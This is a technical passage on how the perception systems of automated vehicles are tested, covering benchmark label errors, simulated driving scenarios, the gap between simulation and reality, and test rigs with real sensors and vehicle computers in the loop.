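All these scores are computed as if the labels were correct. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel the images in four datasets, including KITTI and the street photographs of Cityscapes. In three rounds, people marked every object they could see in an image. Others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained.

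The number of labelled objects rose by 5 percent in Cityscapes and by 60 percent in KITTI. Most of the additional KITTI objects were small, partly hidden or in areas that the original labellers had marked as "don't care", which the official scoring ignores. Under a stricter rule, which counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that people recognised with high agreement, the errors in KITTI were still considerable:

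| Error | Number | Share of original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 961 | 2.4% |
| Badly placed box | 2,174 | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 479 | 1.2% |

An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), found that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. *AutoVDC* (2025) identified 39 wrong labels in its KITTI test set, some of which marked completely hidden objects that nobody could detect.

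The new labels changed the KITTI scores drastically. These are mean average precision figures for boxes in camera images:

| Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L, adapted to KITTI | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L, adapted to KITTI | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, adapted to KITTI | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO, a general detector | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings across the datasets remain largely stable. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first. The three adapted detectors had probably learned to ignore the kinds of object that KITTI's labellers left out, so they fell partly because mistakes were corrected and partly because the benchmark changed which objects it counts. On Cityscapes, where the labels changed less, all six detectors tested scored slightly to moderately higher.

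Boxes in lidar data can also be misplaced because objects move during a sweep. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. If a labeller fits the box to points from the end of the sweep but the label carries the start time, the box is in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. Objects near the recording vehicle were affected as much as distant ones.

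To estimate the effect on scores, they randomly shifted the Argoverse 2 labels by similar amounts. The AP of the detector VoxelNeXt fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, while its lead over its predecessor had been 2.3 points. This drop probably overstates the usual effect, because they had measured the label errors in the ten sequences with the fastest traffic. The result is still a reason to distrust a lead of one or two points on a dataset with many fast vehicles.

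A correct detection can count as an error even at walking pace. In one of Turnbull's frames, the detector's box enclosed a pedestrian's feet better than the labelled box did. The two boxes had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.455, so a benchmark using the usual pedestrian threshold of 0.5 would have counted both a false detection and a missed pedestrian.

### What label errors do to a claim of one miss in 10,000

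The earlier example with invented traffic figures required a detector to miss at most one person in 10,000. Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled pedestrians, but 1 percent of the labels are wrong because they mark a signpost or an empty patch of road. Even a perfect detector would appear to miss 100 people, and nobody could tell from the raw score alone whether it had really missed them.

Engineers can correct this kind of error by reviewing only the apparent misses, which would be about 100 cases rather than all 10,000 labels.

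Unlabelled people are harder to deal with. Suppose the labellers overlooked 240 pedestrians in addition to the 10,000 they labelled, in line with the 2.4 percent of boxes missing from KITTI under the strict rule. If the detector also misses 24 of those 240, its output matches the labels, and nothing prompts an engineer to look. With one miss among the labelled people, the detector has missed 25 people in 10,240, or one in 410, although the benchmark reports one in 10,000. The detector is likely to miss some of the same people as the labellers, because a person in deep shadow is hard for both to see.

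Software can help find missing labels, but not reliably. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested on KITTI listed the detector's highest-confidence boxes that had no matching label. At its best setting, it found 62 percent of the label errors, and 57 percent of its suggestions were real errors. It can't find a person the detector also missed. For that, a team needs a second source, such as another sensor or people who search the images without seeing the existing labels. Experts who checked a sample of the new KITTI labels found that 11.6 percent of the visible objects were still unlabelled.

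Missing labels do less harm when a team compares two versions of a detector on the same frames, because the same labels are missing for both. If version B finds 300 more labelled pedestrians than version A with no more false detections, it is very probably better on scenes of this kind. But the benchmark can't measure to within one in 10,000 what share of people either version would miss on the road.

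## Simulated driving scenarios with synthetic sensor data

A simulator places every object in the scene, so it has an exact list of what is there and doesn't need the human labels that a benchmark relies on. Simulated tests are also usually closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions affect what happens next, so a test can end in a collision rather than just a score for the detector. The drawback is that the camera images and lidar points are artificial.

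### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

A scenario test starts from a few numbers. Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) uses five parameters for a scenario with a pedestrian. The values here are invented:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 1 m/s |
| Distance ahead of the car | 35 m |
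| Distance to the side, from the middle of the car's path | 2.4 m |
| Walking direction | 90 degrees to the car's path |

The engineer adds a street map, the weather and a parked van that hides the pedestrian for the first half second. The test then repeats three steps many times a second:

1. The simulator draws the scene as each camera would see it and calculates where each laser beam would hit. As long as the van is in the way, no pixel or lidar point comes from the pedestrian.
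2. The driving software, from sensing to control, processes these data as if they came from real sensors and issues steering and braking commands.
3. The simulator applies the commands to a model of the car, moves the car and the pedestrian forward by a fraction of a second, and draws the scene again.

For the verdict, a program measures the gap between the car's outline and every other object throughout the run. If B₀(t) is the outline of the car at time t and Bₙ(t) that of object n, the minimum distance is

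d = min over all t and n of distance( B₀(t), Bₙ(t) )

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, use this measure and count a run as a failure if d is zero. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the result in the van scenario depends on how soon the car brakes once the pedestrian is in view:

| Time from first view to braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Car stops 3.2 m short |
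| 0.6 s | Car stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.9 s | Car hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h |

The first two runs pass. If a new network reacts 0.2 seconds later than the old one, an engineer will notice the delay only by comparing the distances.

Each set of values is one concrete scenario. Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 combinations. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 176 seconds per scenario, nearly all of it for the simulation, so one computer would take 204 days to run them all. Developers therefore try to pick the combinations most likely to cause trouble.

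### Perfect object lists and imitated errors

A team that only wants to test its planner can skip the rendering and have the simulator send the planner a list of every object's exact position and speed, which takes far less computing. In the van scenario, this list may include the pedestrian while the van still hides them, and the car then starts braking half a second too early. Even if the simulator removes hidden objects from the list, passing the test provides no evidence about the detector, because the detector never ran.

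A perception error model takes the simulator's exact list of objects and alters it the way a real detector might, by deleting some objects, shifting others and adding a few that don't exist. Developers estimate the error rates from labelled recordings, usually with separate rates for different distances and degrees of concealment.

The model also has to imitate the clustering of misses described earlier. Let a be the probability that the detector misses a person it found in the previous frame, and b the probability that it misses a person it also missed in the previous frame. In the long run,

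share of frames missed = a / (a + 1 − b)

With a = 0.022 and b = 0.8, the detector misses the object in about 10 percent of frames, and a gap lasts five frames on average. At ten frames a second, 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent, of the gaps last at least one second. A model with independent misses would produce almost no gaps this long and would make the simulated car look much safer than it is.

A model of the detector's errors lets developers run many thousands of simulations with little compute, but it includes only the kinds of error that occurred in the recordings. Developers can't use it to discover that the detector fails on an unfamiliar object, and they have to estimate it again after retraining the detector.

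Wang and colleagues tried a crude version of this on Pylot, a research driving system with separate modules. They took 100 simulated drives without a failure and randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around detected objects. With errors of up to 10, 20 and 50 percent, the car failed in 3, 6 and 19 percent of runs. Most errors of this kind are harmless, as expected if many boxes belong to vehicles that are not in the way. But the experiment included no missed objects. Random shifts also partly cancel out from one frame to the next, whereas a real detector may place the same car too far left for several seconds.

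### Searching for collisions that perception causes

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* introduced SimsV, a search tool that can use neuron coverage to choose test scenes for Apollo. SimsV starts with single-obstacle scenes and changes them step by step by adding, removing, moving or rotating an obstacle, swapping two obstacles, or changing an obstacle's speed. Apollo 7.0 then drives through each new scene for five seconds in the LGSVL simulator. SimsV compares Apollo's object list with the simulator's in about 50 frames. It keeps the scene for further changes if the scene activates new neurons or, in another version of the search, if more obstacles go undetected.

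With camera and lidar combined, Apollo missed at least 40 percent of obstacles in half of the 300 rounds (a median recall of 0.6). In the median round, it detected cars in 80 percent of the frames but pedestrians in only 30 percent.

The researchers then selected dangerous-looking scenes from 1,200 rounds and let them run for up to 45 seconds. They report 11 rounds with a bad outcome, but the cases they list add up to 13: eight collisions, one needless stop, and four drives that ended in the wrong place. In one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45 percent of the frames over four seconds. It detected them in every frame only in the last half second, which was too late. In another, it never detected a deer crossing the road, but it avoided a pedestrian of normal height in the same position.

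They worked out the causes by hand and often found a chain of errors rather than a single error. For example, Apollo's planner chose a path very close to a pedestrian whom the detector had not yet found, and the detector then missed the pedestrian at close range too.

The tool searched for difficult scenes and the researchers extended only some of them, so eleven in 1,200 is not a failure rate. The low detection rate for pedestrians is also hard to interpret, because a network trained on real people may detect LGSVL's 11 pedestrian models less reliably. The researchers confirmed that the sensor data reached Apollo intact, but they did not test whether Apollo detects real people better in the same positions.

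MoDitector, a tool by Wang and colleagues, automatically attributes each collision to a module. It runs Pylot in the simulator CARLA and measures the errors of the perception, prediction, planning and control modules separately. If the perception module puts an object's bounding box in the wrong place, MoDitector shifts the object's true path by the same amount before measuring the prediction error, so that the misplaced box doesn't count against the prediction module. It counts a collision as a perception failure only if the perception module made an error in the half second before the collision and the other three did not.

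The measure of perception error has weaknesses. For N detected objects at distances dₙ, and a perception range D, it is

E = 1 − 1/N × Σ [ (D − dₙ)/D × IoUₙ ]

The module counts as faulty if E exceeds 0.5. Suppose the range is 50 metres and the only detected object is a car 30 metres away with a perfect box. E is then 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, so the module counts as faulty even though there is no error. A pedestrian whom the detector misses entirely does not raise E, because E covers only the N detected objects.

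Wang and colleagues therefore needed another check. They repeated each collision with the module's output replaced by correct values from the simulator. If the car no longer crashed, the module's errors had probably caused the collision. These are totals for four road situations, such as merging onto a motorway and turning left at a junction, averaged over three repetitions:

| Module | Collisions assigned by MoDitector | Same, for the best other search method | No collision in the corrected rerun |
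|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

The 89.2 percent for perception is fairly good evidence that the tool detects what it is meant to detect, despite the formula. The two 100 percent figures are weaker evidence, because the "correct" output for planning and control was to brake immediately, which prevents most collisions whatever their cause.

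The strict rule excludes many collisions. When Wang and colleagues ran two earlier search tools on Pylot, 47 of 98 collisions with one tool and 190 of 265 with the other were not attributed to a single module. These would include chains of errors like those in Apollo. MoDitector therefore gives a perception team clear examples to work on, but its counts do not measure what share of collisions perception causes.

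### Scenarios derived from how sensors work

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework bases its scenarios on physics so that different companies can use the same list, whereas search tools find the weaknesses of one system. The framework divides what can go wrong into perception disturbances (such as fog), traffic disturbances (such as a car cutting in) and vehicle-dynamics disturbances (such as an icy road). Version 4.0, from March 2026, has 58 traffic scenarios with other vehicles and adds eight with pedestrians.

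For perception disturbances, the framework contains large tables for radar, lidar and cameras. Each row is a cause, which can lie in the car and its sensors, in the surroundings, or in the object itself. Each column is a physical mechanism by which a sensor or its software goes wrong. The entries rate the effect as small, medium or great. These examples could all affect the pedestrian behind the van:

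| Cause | Sensor | Mechanism | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes that reflect little light | Lidar | Weak returning signal | Missed detection |
| Raindrops | Lidar | Weaker signal, and reflections from the drops | Missed or false detection |
| Clothes of the same colour as the background | Camera | Low contrast | Missed detection |
| Dashboard reflected in the windscreen | Camera | A second image over the scene | Missed or false detection |
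| Crash barrier | Radar | Unwanted reflections | Missed or false detection |

The columns keep the number of tests manageable. Developers can treat causes that work through the same mechanism as interchangeable and test only one, provided it is at least as severe as anything the car should expect in the places and weather it is designed for. The limits on severity come from weather statistics and the law. For example, if the authorities close a road when visibility falls below 50 metres, developers need not test thicker fog on it.

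Developers then combine a perception disturbance with a traffic scenario. They might repeat the van scenario with the pedestrian in a dark coat, and again in heavy rain. The car has to avoid every collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. This rule applies to the whole system, so a weak lidar signal is acceptable if the camera or radar detects the pedestrian in time.

The method gives developers a reason for including each test, unlike a collection of recorded clips. But two causes with the same mechanism may affect a neural network differently. Mud and snow can both cover part of a camera's view, and a network trained in a warm country may handle only the mud. The camera tables have a column for objects missing from the training data, but developers can't use sensor physics to identify those objects.

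Heavy rain and low sun are hard to produce on demand at a test track, so developers often have to simulate them. An annex of more than 100 pages in the framework covers how to check whether a virtual environment reproduces such disturbances correctly.

### Three ways to make sensor data

CARLA and LGSVL use game engines, the software behind video games. Artists build three-dimensional models of streets, cars and people, and the program calculates how light and laser beams travel between them. Engineers can change everything in the scene and know the exact position of every object. However, the models lack detail. A real laser pulse returns differently from wet asphalt, black paint and a reflective jacket, but a simple engine simulates much the same return from all three. There are also few models, so a detector that finds all 11 of LGSVL's pedestrians has not necessarily been tested on a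 person in a wheelchair.

Another method reconstructs a street from a recorded drive. A program adjusts a three-dimensional model, often made of millions of small coloured blobs, until the images it produces match the recorded ones. Engineers can then move the car off its original path, remove a vehicle or insert one. NVIDIA's AlpaSim, an open-source simulator released in January 2026, can render such scenes while a driving system controls the car. The street looks realistic because it comes from real images, but the model has gaps wherever the sensors could not see. For example, it lacks the area hidden behind a parked van, from which a simulated pedestrian would have to emerge. The images also tend to get worse the further the simulated car moves from the recorded path.

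Generative world models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of video to predict the next sensor data from the previous data and the car's actions. They can simulate a street without artists to model it or a recording of it. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data together, and can produce events that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. Tesla's video generator, which makes the company's replays of old failures closed-loop, works on the same principle.

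The sensor data a world model generates may not match the requested scene, so the request is not reliable ground truth. If an engineer asks for a pedestrian 35 metres ahead and the network draws one at 33 metres, the minimum distance is wrong by 2 metres, five times the margin in the run that ended 0.4 metres short. If the pedestrian disappears for a few frames, a detector that reports nothing in those frames is correct, but checking it against the request would count a miss. Engineers therefore have to compare the generated data with the requested scene, using people or another detector, which brings back some of the labelling problems that simulation was supposed to avoid.

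### The simulation-to-reality gap

A simulated image can look real to a person and still affect a detector differently from a photograph. The simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between what a system senses or does in simulation and in the corresponding real situation, can distort test results. If the simulated street is easier than the real one, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives developers false confidence. If artificial images confuse the detector, developers spend time on faults that the real car doesn't have.

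Suppose a company runs 100 scenarios both in a simulator and on a test track:

| | Collision on the track | No collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in simulation | 6 | 9 |
| No collision in simulation | 4 | 81 |

The simulation found six of the ten real collisions, and nine of the 15 collisions it reported were false alarms. These figures are more useful than the number of cases in which the two verdicts agree, which is 87, because a simulator that never reported a collision would agree in 90.

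*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these studies, 76 percent tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Although 94 percent reported some kind of measurement or validation, only 61 studies (26 percent) reported metrics from more than one of four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

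A study that uses only one family of measures may show that its images have become more like photographs without showing that the car now brakes in the same place. Even with several families, a study can report the results side by side without finding out which difference changed a test result.

An experiment on a model car comes closer to separating the causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the car a camera and a short-range depth sensor, built a digital copy of it, and ran hundreds of tests on two indoor tracks. They used four set-ups:

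| Set-up | Sensor data | Movement of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Synthetic | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Synthetic | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real |
| Real world | Real | Real |

The researchers could study two parts of the gap between simulation and the real world separately. They compared simulation only with vehicle in the loop to see the effect of how the car moves, and vehicle in the loop with the real world to see the effect of the sensor data. For mixed reality, they laid the virtual obstacle over the real camera image. In the depth data, they kept the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel, so a virtual box could hide a real wall.

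The tests covered a modular system and an end-to-end system. Differences in sensor data changed the driving more than differences in the car's movement did, and mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. This supports improving the simulated sensor data before refining the tyre model. But the larger track measured only 6 by 5 metres and had a flat, dry floor. The tyre model could matter much more for a full-size car braking on a wet motorway.

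### One scenario, different verdicts

The same simulated scenario can also produce different results from one run to the next. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, used eight search tools to generate 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, and the car collided in 658 of them. They then reran each of these 658 scenarios nine times without changing anything. Between 86 and 91 percent of the collisions happened again in each round of reruns, but only 471 of the 658 (72 percent) happened in all nine.

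In one scenario, a stationary car blocks Apollo's lane while another car waits at a red light. Apollo sometimes pulls up beside the waiting car, turns left from the wrong lane and hits it. In 16 of 20 simulations, Apollo stopped behind the waiting car and there was no collision.

Huai and colleagues traced the variation to timing. Apollo's modules run at the same time and send each other messages, and the planner uses the latest message from each of the others. If the computer is slightly busier in one run, a message arrives just after the planner has started instead of just before, and the planner works with an older position. A small difference in one plan changes the car's position, which changes the next plan.

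The planner itself gave the same output whenever it received the same input. Huai and colleagues therefore saved the messages from the run with the collision, reconstructed the planner's input at each moment, and ran the planner alone on it. This reproduced the faulty plan every time in all 658 cases, turning unstable tests into repeatable tests of hand-written code. They do not test perception, because the perception module's messages are part of the fixed input.

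Perception tests should therefore repeat the whole scenario. If a car collides in 20 percent of runs, a single run passes four times out of five. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collision, an engineer needs 14 runs, since 0.8¹⁴ is 0.04. After a repair, one clean run of a scenario that used to fail occasionally is almost no evidence that the new network is better, so a team comparing two networks should compare how often each one fails.

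Engineers can remove much of the variation by making the simulator wait until the driving software has finished each frame, as Wang and colleagues did in CARLA. But a slow detector may then cause no harm in the test, and the delays that stopped Autoware from changing lanes, described earlier, could disappear. A team may therefore need to run the simulator with waiting to compare networks fairly and without it to find out whether they are fast enough.

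### End-to-end systems

Most of the methods in this section compare the system's list of objects with the simulator's list. An end-to-end system may not produce such a list, in which case MoDitector would have no separate perception output to replace with correct values. Testers can then check only the planned trajectory or the steering command, and recordings are a poor test of either.

In 2020, Haq and colleagues compared offline and online tests of networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. The offline, or open-loop, tests measured the error in the angle on fixed images. In the online tests, the network steered a simulated car, and the researchers measured how far it strayed from the middle of the lane. Large offline errors always led to serious safety violations online, but the offline tests missed many of the violations found online. In a 2021 follow-up, they looked for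 situations in which the less demanding offline test could replace the online one, and found none that they could identify in advance.

If the front wheels of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase always point half a degree too far left, the car will be 1.2 metres off course after two seconds at 50 km/h. If the error instead alternates between half a degree left and half a degree right in successive frames, the car hardly leaves its line. The average size of the error is the same in both cases, so an offline score cannot distinguish them. In the first case, the camera also starts to view the road from an unusual position, where the network may make larger errors. A closed-loop test includes this effect.

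These results are compatible with the high correlation that Schreier and colleagues found between detection scores and driving performance. Schreier and colleagues ranked detectors by average performance, using the same planner with each, whereas Haq and colleagues asked whether an offline test finds the particular situations in which a car fails.

Developers can still score some intermediate results as they would any detector's. Many end-to-end networks have additional outputs for objects, lanes or traffic lights, and Tesla's can produce them on request. A miss is a useful warning, but a correct detection proves less than it would in a modular system, because the object output and the trajectory may come from different branches of the network. The network can therefore detect a pedestrian and still plan a path that hits them.

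A pair of simulations can test that connection. The engineer renders the van scenario with and without the pedestrian and compares the planned trajectories. If the car plans the same speed in both, the pedestrian had no effect on its driving, whatever the object output contains. This metamorphic test needs no labels, but it shows only that the network reacts. It doesn't show whether the reaction is sufficient, since a car that slows only from 50 to 45 km/h would also pass.

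The engineer can check whether the reaction is sufficient by comparing each planned trajectory with the pedestrian's true path, which the simulator provides. The reaction time is the number of frames between the pedestrian's first appearance and the first plan that avoids them. In the van scenario, which runs at ten frames a second, a reaction time of six frames leaves a gap of 0.4 metres, and nine frames lead to a collision. The reaction time combines seeing and deciding, so it does not show which of the two was slow. Developers of a modular system would need to know that to choose which module to change, but developers of an end-to-end system would retrain the same network in either case.

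## Tests that put real sensors and computers in the loop

A reaction time measured in a simulated drive applies only to the computer that ran the software. In a car, the same software runs on a smaller computer, and its data come through a lens or an antenna and several metres of cable. In the van scenario, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds would turn a gap of 0.4 metres into a collision.

### What software tests leave out

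When a car leaves a dark tunnel, its camera has to shorten the exposure within a few frames or the image turns white. A recording contains the exposures that the original camera chose, so replaying it can't reveal that a new exposure program reacts too slowly. Replaying a recorded list of radar detections similarly skips the signal processing that produced the list. If a lidar time stamp is wrong by 10 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h misplaces a parked car by 14 centimetres. Overloaded data links can also lose frames, and a single camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second sends about 750 million bits a second.

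The vehicle computer adds delays, and developers often compress a network to make it fit. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes weights that have little effect. An 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart. Together, these small rounding errors can change a detection score, as can differences between software libraries. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, describes practitioners' reports of retesting in simulation after such changes. It also notes that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing sensor effects or hardware timing.

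Developers can replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step:

| Set-up | Faults it can reveal | What remains artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Data injected into the vehicle computer | Slow processing, rounding errors, lost messages | All sensor data |
| Signals fed to the sensor's electronics | Slow exposure control, faulty radar signal processing | Scene, lens and antenna |
| Screen or target simulator in front of the sensor | Dirty lens, damaged antenna, misaligned sensor | The light or radio waves that arrive |
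| Real car on a track with virtual road users | Late braking, unexpected vehicle movement | Road users, and often all sensor data |
| Real car on a track with dummies | Faults anywhere from the lens to the brakes | The dummies and the sparse surroundings |

### Data injected into the vehicle computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the computer intended for the car while other equipment supplies the inputs (*SimPRIVE*, 2025). *LGSVL Simulator* (2020) describes a closed-loop version with two machines. One simulates the street and sends sensor data to the other, which runs the driving software and returns commands in the format it would use in a real car. Engineers can also feed in a recording, but the test is then open-loop.

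The simulator has to keep up with the real computer. If a new scene is due every 100 milliseconds but takes 150 to draw, the car brakes late because of the test equipment. Engineers therefore have to measure the test equipment's delay as well as the software's.

*From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test bench that combines a central vehicle computer with a real camera and the CARLA simulator. The camera-based detection processed five frames a second and was not synchronised with the simulation. At that rate, a person can be in view for up to 0.2 seconds before the next frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. The delay before emergency braking depended strongly on the frame rate.

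Some rigs with real equipment don't test perception. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that can send a vehicle's computer the movements of surrounding vehicles instead of sensor data. The rig in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) uses a physical model car but has no camera function.

### Signals behind the lens or antenna

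To include the camera's electronics in the test, engineers disconnect the image chip and send artificial pixel values to the processor behind it. The processor then adjusts colours and exposure as it would on the road. For a closed-loop test of exposure control, the rig has to read each exposure time the processor requests and brighten or darken the next image to match. Synthetic scenes suit this better than recordings, because a sky recorded as pure white contains no detail to recover.

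Radar electronics need a different signal. Hudec and Adler (2020) explain in *On the Testing of Advanced Automotive Radar Sensors* that common car radars transmit at 76 to 77 gigahertz and continuously vary the frequency. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from a car 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds, when the radar is transmitting 4 megahertz higher. The radar mixes the two signals and calculates the distance from this difference. Engineers can therefore imitate the car by feeding a 4-megahertz signal into the electronics behind the antenna.

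Feeding an artificial signal into a radar's electronics, past the antenna, can reveal an error in the distance calculation, but not a damaged antenna or a bumper whose paint weakens the radio waves, because the signal never passes through either.

### Imitated radar and lidar echoes

A radar target simulator tests the antenna too. According to Hudec and Adler, it typically stands 0.5 to 1 metre in front of the radar, receives the signal, changes it and sends it back. To imitate a car 60 metres away that is approaching at 10 metres per second, it needs these values for a 76.5-gigahertz radar:

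delay = 2 × 60 / (3 × 10⁸) = 0.4 microseconds

frequency shift = 2 × 10 × 76.5 × 10⁹ / (3 × 10⁸) = 5,100 hertz

If the simulator stands 1 metre away, the signal already travels 1 of the 60 metres through the air, so the circuits supply the delay for the other 59. The simulator also has to reproduce the echo's strength, which falls with the fourth power of distance, so the returned signal must become 16 times stronger as the imaginary car approaches from 60 to 30 metres.

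The simulator's circuits also delay the signal. If the delay is at least 0.1 microseconds, the rig can't imitate anything closer than about 15 metres, which excludes many dangerous situations. One design described by Hudec and Adler therefore uses digital circuits for distant targets and analogue ones for near targets. The rig also adds noise in proportion to the strength of each echo, so the noise from a simulated lorry's strong echo could hide a simulated pedestrian's weak one. Engineers might then mistake a limitation of the rig for a weakness of the radar.

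Direction is harder to imitate than distance or speed. A radar works out the direction of an object by comparing the echo at several receiving antennas. If one simulator antenna sends all the echoes, the radar places every object in the same direction. Two cars 3.5 metres apart in neighbouring lanes are 3.3 degrees apart when seen from 60 metres away, so simulator antennas 1 metre from the radar would have to be 6 centimetres apart. For cars 10 metres away, the antennas would have to be 35 centimetres apart.

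Hudec and Adler describe a rig with five movable antennas, which can imitate five targets in different directions. But a modern high-resolution radar receives separate echoes from many parts of a single car. Imitating twenty cars with ten strongly reflecting parts each would take 200 echoes, each with its own delay, frequency shift, strength and direction. A large array of fixed antennas could produce them. This idea was published in 1987 for testing missile radars, but Hudec and Adler report that the circuits for each antenna were still too expensive in 2020.

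Researchers have since looked for ways to do more with fewer antennas. *Arbitrary Angle of Arrival in Radar Target Simulation* (2021) proposes a method for placing a virtual target at any angle, and *Two-Dimensional Arbitrary Angle of Arrival in Radar Target Simulation* (2022) extends it to vertical angles. Even with one target, the direction the radar detects can differ from the simulator's actual position, an error that *Quasi-Monostatic Antenna Displacement in Radar Target Simulation* (2022) investigates. *Multi-feed Plane Wave Generator for Compact OTA Multi-Target Emulation* (September 2026) addresses joint control of angle, delay and frequency shift for several targets.

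A lidar target simulator detects a laser pulse and sends another back after a delay. To imitate an object 60 metres away, the delay must be 0.4 microseconds, and an error of a billionth of a second shifts the point by 15 centimetres. A lidar that measures 100,000 points per sweep, ten times a second, sends out at least a million pulses a second in different directions. Imitating one flat object is therefore much easier than imitating a street, where neighbouring pulses may hit a person, a fence or nothing.

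### Cameras in front of a screen

Testers can place a camera in front of a screen that shows a whole street. *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* describes an open-loop test in which a Mobileye camera faced a monitor showing a simulated drive. The monitor has to fill the camera's view without reflections, and its refresh rate should be at least twice the camera's frame rate. The bench in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) is closed-loop. It projects a scene in front of a real automated car's camera and updates the scene as the car steers and brakes. A person on a cycling simulator rides through the same scene, so the car and the cyclist can react to each other.

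A screen is much dimmer than low sun and gives a pair of cameras no real depth. Langer, Bauder and colleagues (2024), in *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method*, found further problems when they mounted a tablet in front of production cars' cameras. They played night scenes and recorded whether the automatic headlights dimmed for another vehicle:

| Vehicle on the screen | Tesla Model 3 dimmed | Volkswagen ID.3 dimmed |
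|---|---|---|
| Oncoming | 1 of 7 | 28 of 28 |
| Ahead in the same lane | 11 of 11 | 0 of 16 |
| Crossing from the right | 0 of 3 | 0 of 16 |

Before the tests, both cars and a Volkswagen T-Cross had shown no irregularities in real traffic at night. The researchers give no counts for those drives, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the set-up caused many of the missing reactions. With two other tablets, the Tesla reacted in all three scenes. The T-Cross couldn't complete the test because it displayed a message to clean the windscreen.

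Even the Tesla's correct reactions were not evidence that it had detected a vehicle. Plain white, red, green and blue images also made it dim its lights. In every successful run for which the researchers analysed the car's internal data, the recorded reason for dimming was ambient light. The tablet was also so close to the camera that the image was blurred. The ID.3's behaviour was more encouraging because it dimmed only part of its beam as the oncoming car passed. But without its internal data, the researchers could not tell whether it had recognised a car or only a moving bright spot.

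Few published studies put real sensors in the loop. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted three studies with a camera in the loop, one with a lidar and one with a radar, among 56 that used real equipment to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. The equipment maker dSPACE describes its test environment, which stimulates the sensors of a complete vehicle, as "almost identical to the real world". That is a sales claim, and a buyer would need matched runs on the road to check it.

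### A real car with virtual or dummy road users

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test on a track, a real car drives across an empty area while a computer supplies virtual surroundings. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration* points out that this removes the need to build and validate a model of the car's movement. Such models can be very inaccurate. In the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the simulated car travelled 30 percent farther than the real one when given the same throttle commands.

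That experiment also gives the clearest measured comparison with real drives. The researchers placed one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and counted the runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track. They also tested the end-to-end system in a second room that was not in its training data:

| System and course | Real drive | Real sensor data with virtual objects | Real car with synthetic sensor data | Simulation only |
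|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles at the bend | 4 of 8 failed | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles at the bend | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Using a real car did not help the end-to-end system at the bend, because its network still received synthetic images. The developers had trained it on real images, and this mismatch probably explains the five failures. Simulation gave false alarms at the bend and missed failures in the unfamiliar room. The researchers traced the modular system's failures to perception by giving its planner the exact obstacle positions, after which the real car completed all eight runs.

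The samples are small, so the difference between two and four failures in eight runs may be due to chance, though the difference between none and five failures in five runs is much less likely to be. The modular system found obstacles with a conventional clustering program, so only the end-to-end results concern a learned component. The researchers ran the software on a workstation in all four set-ups, so the experiment did not measure the delays of a vehicle computer.

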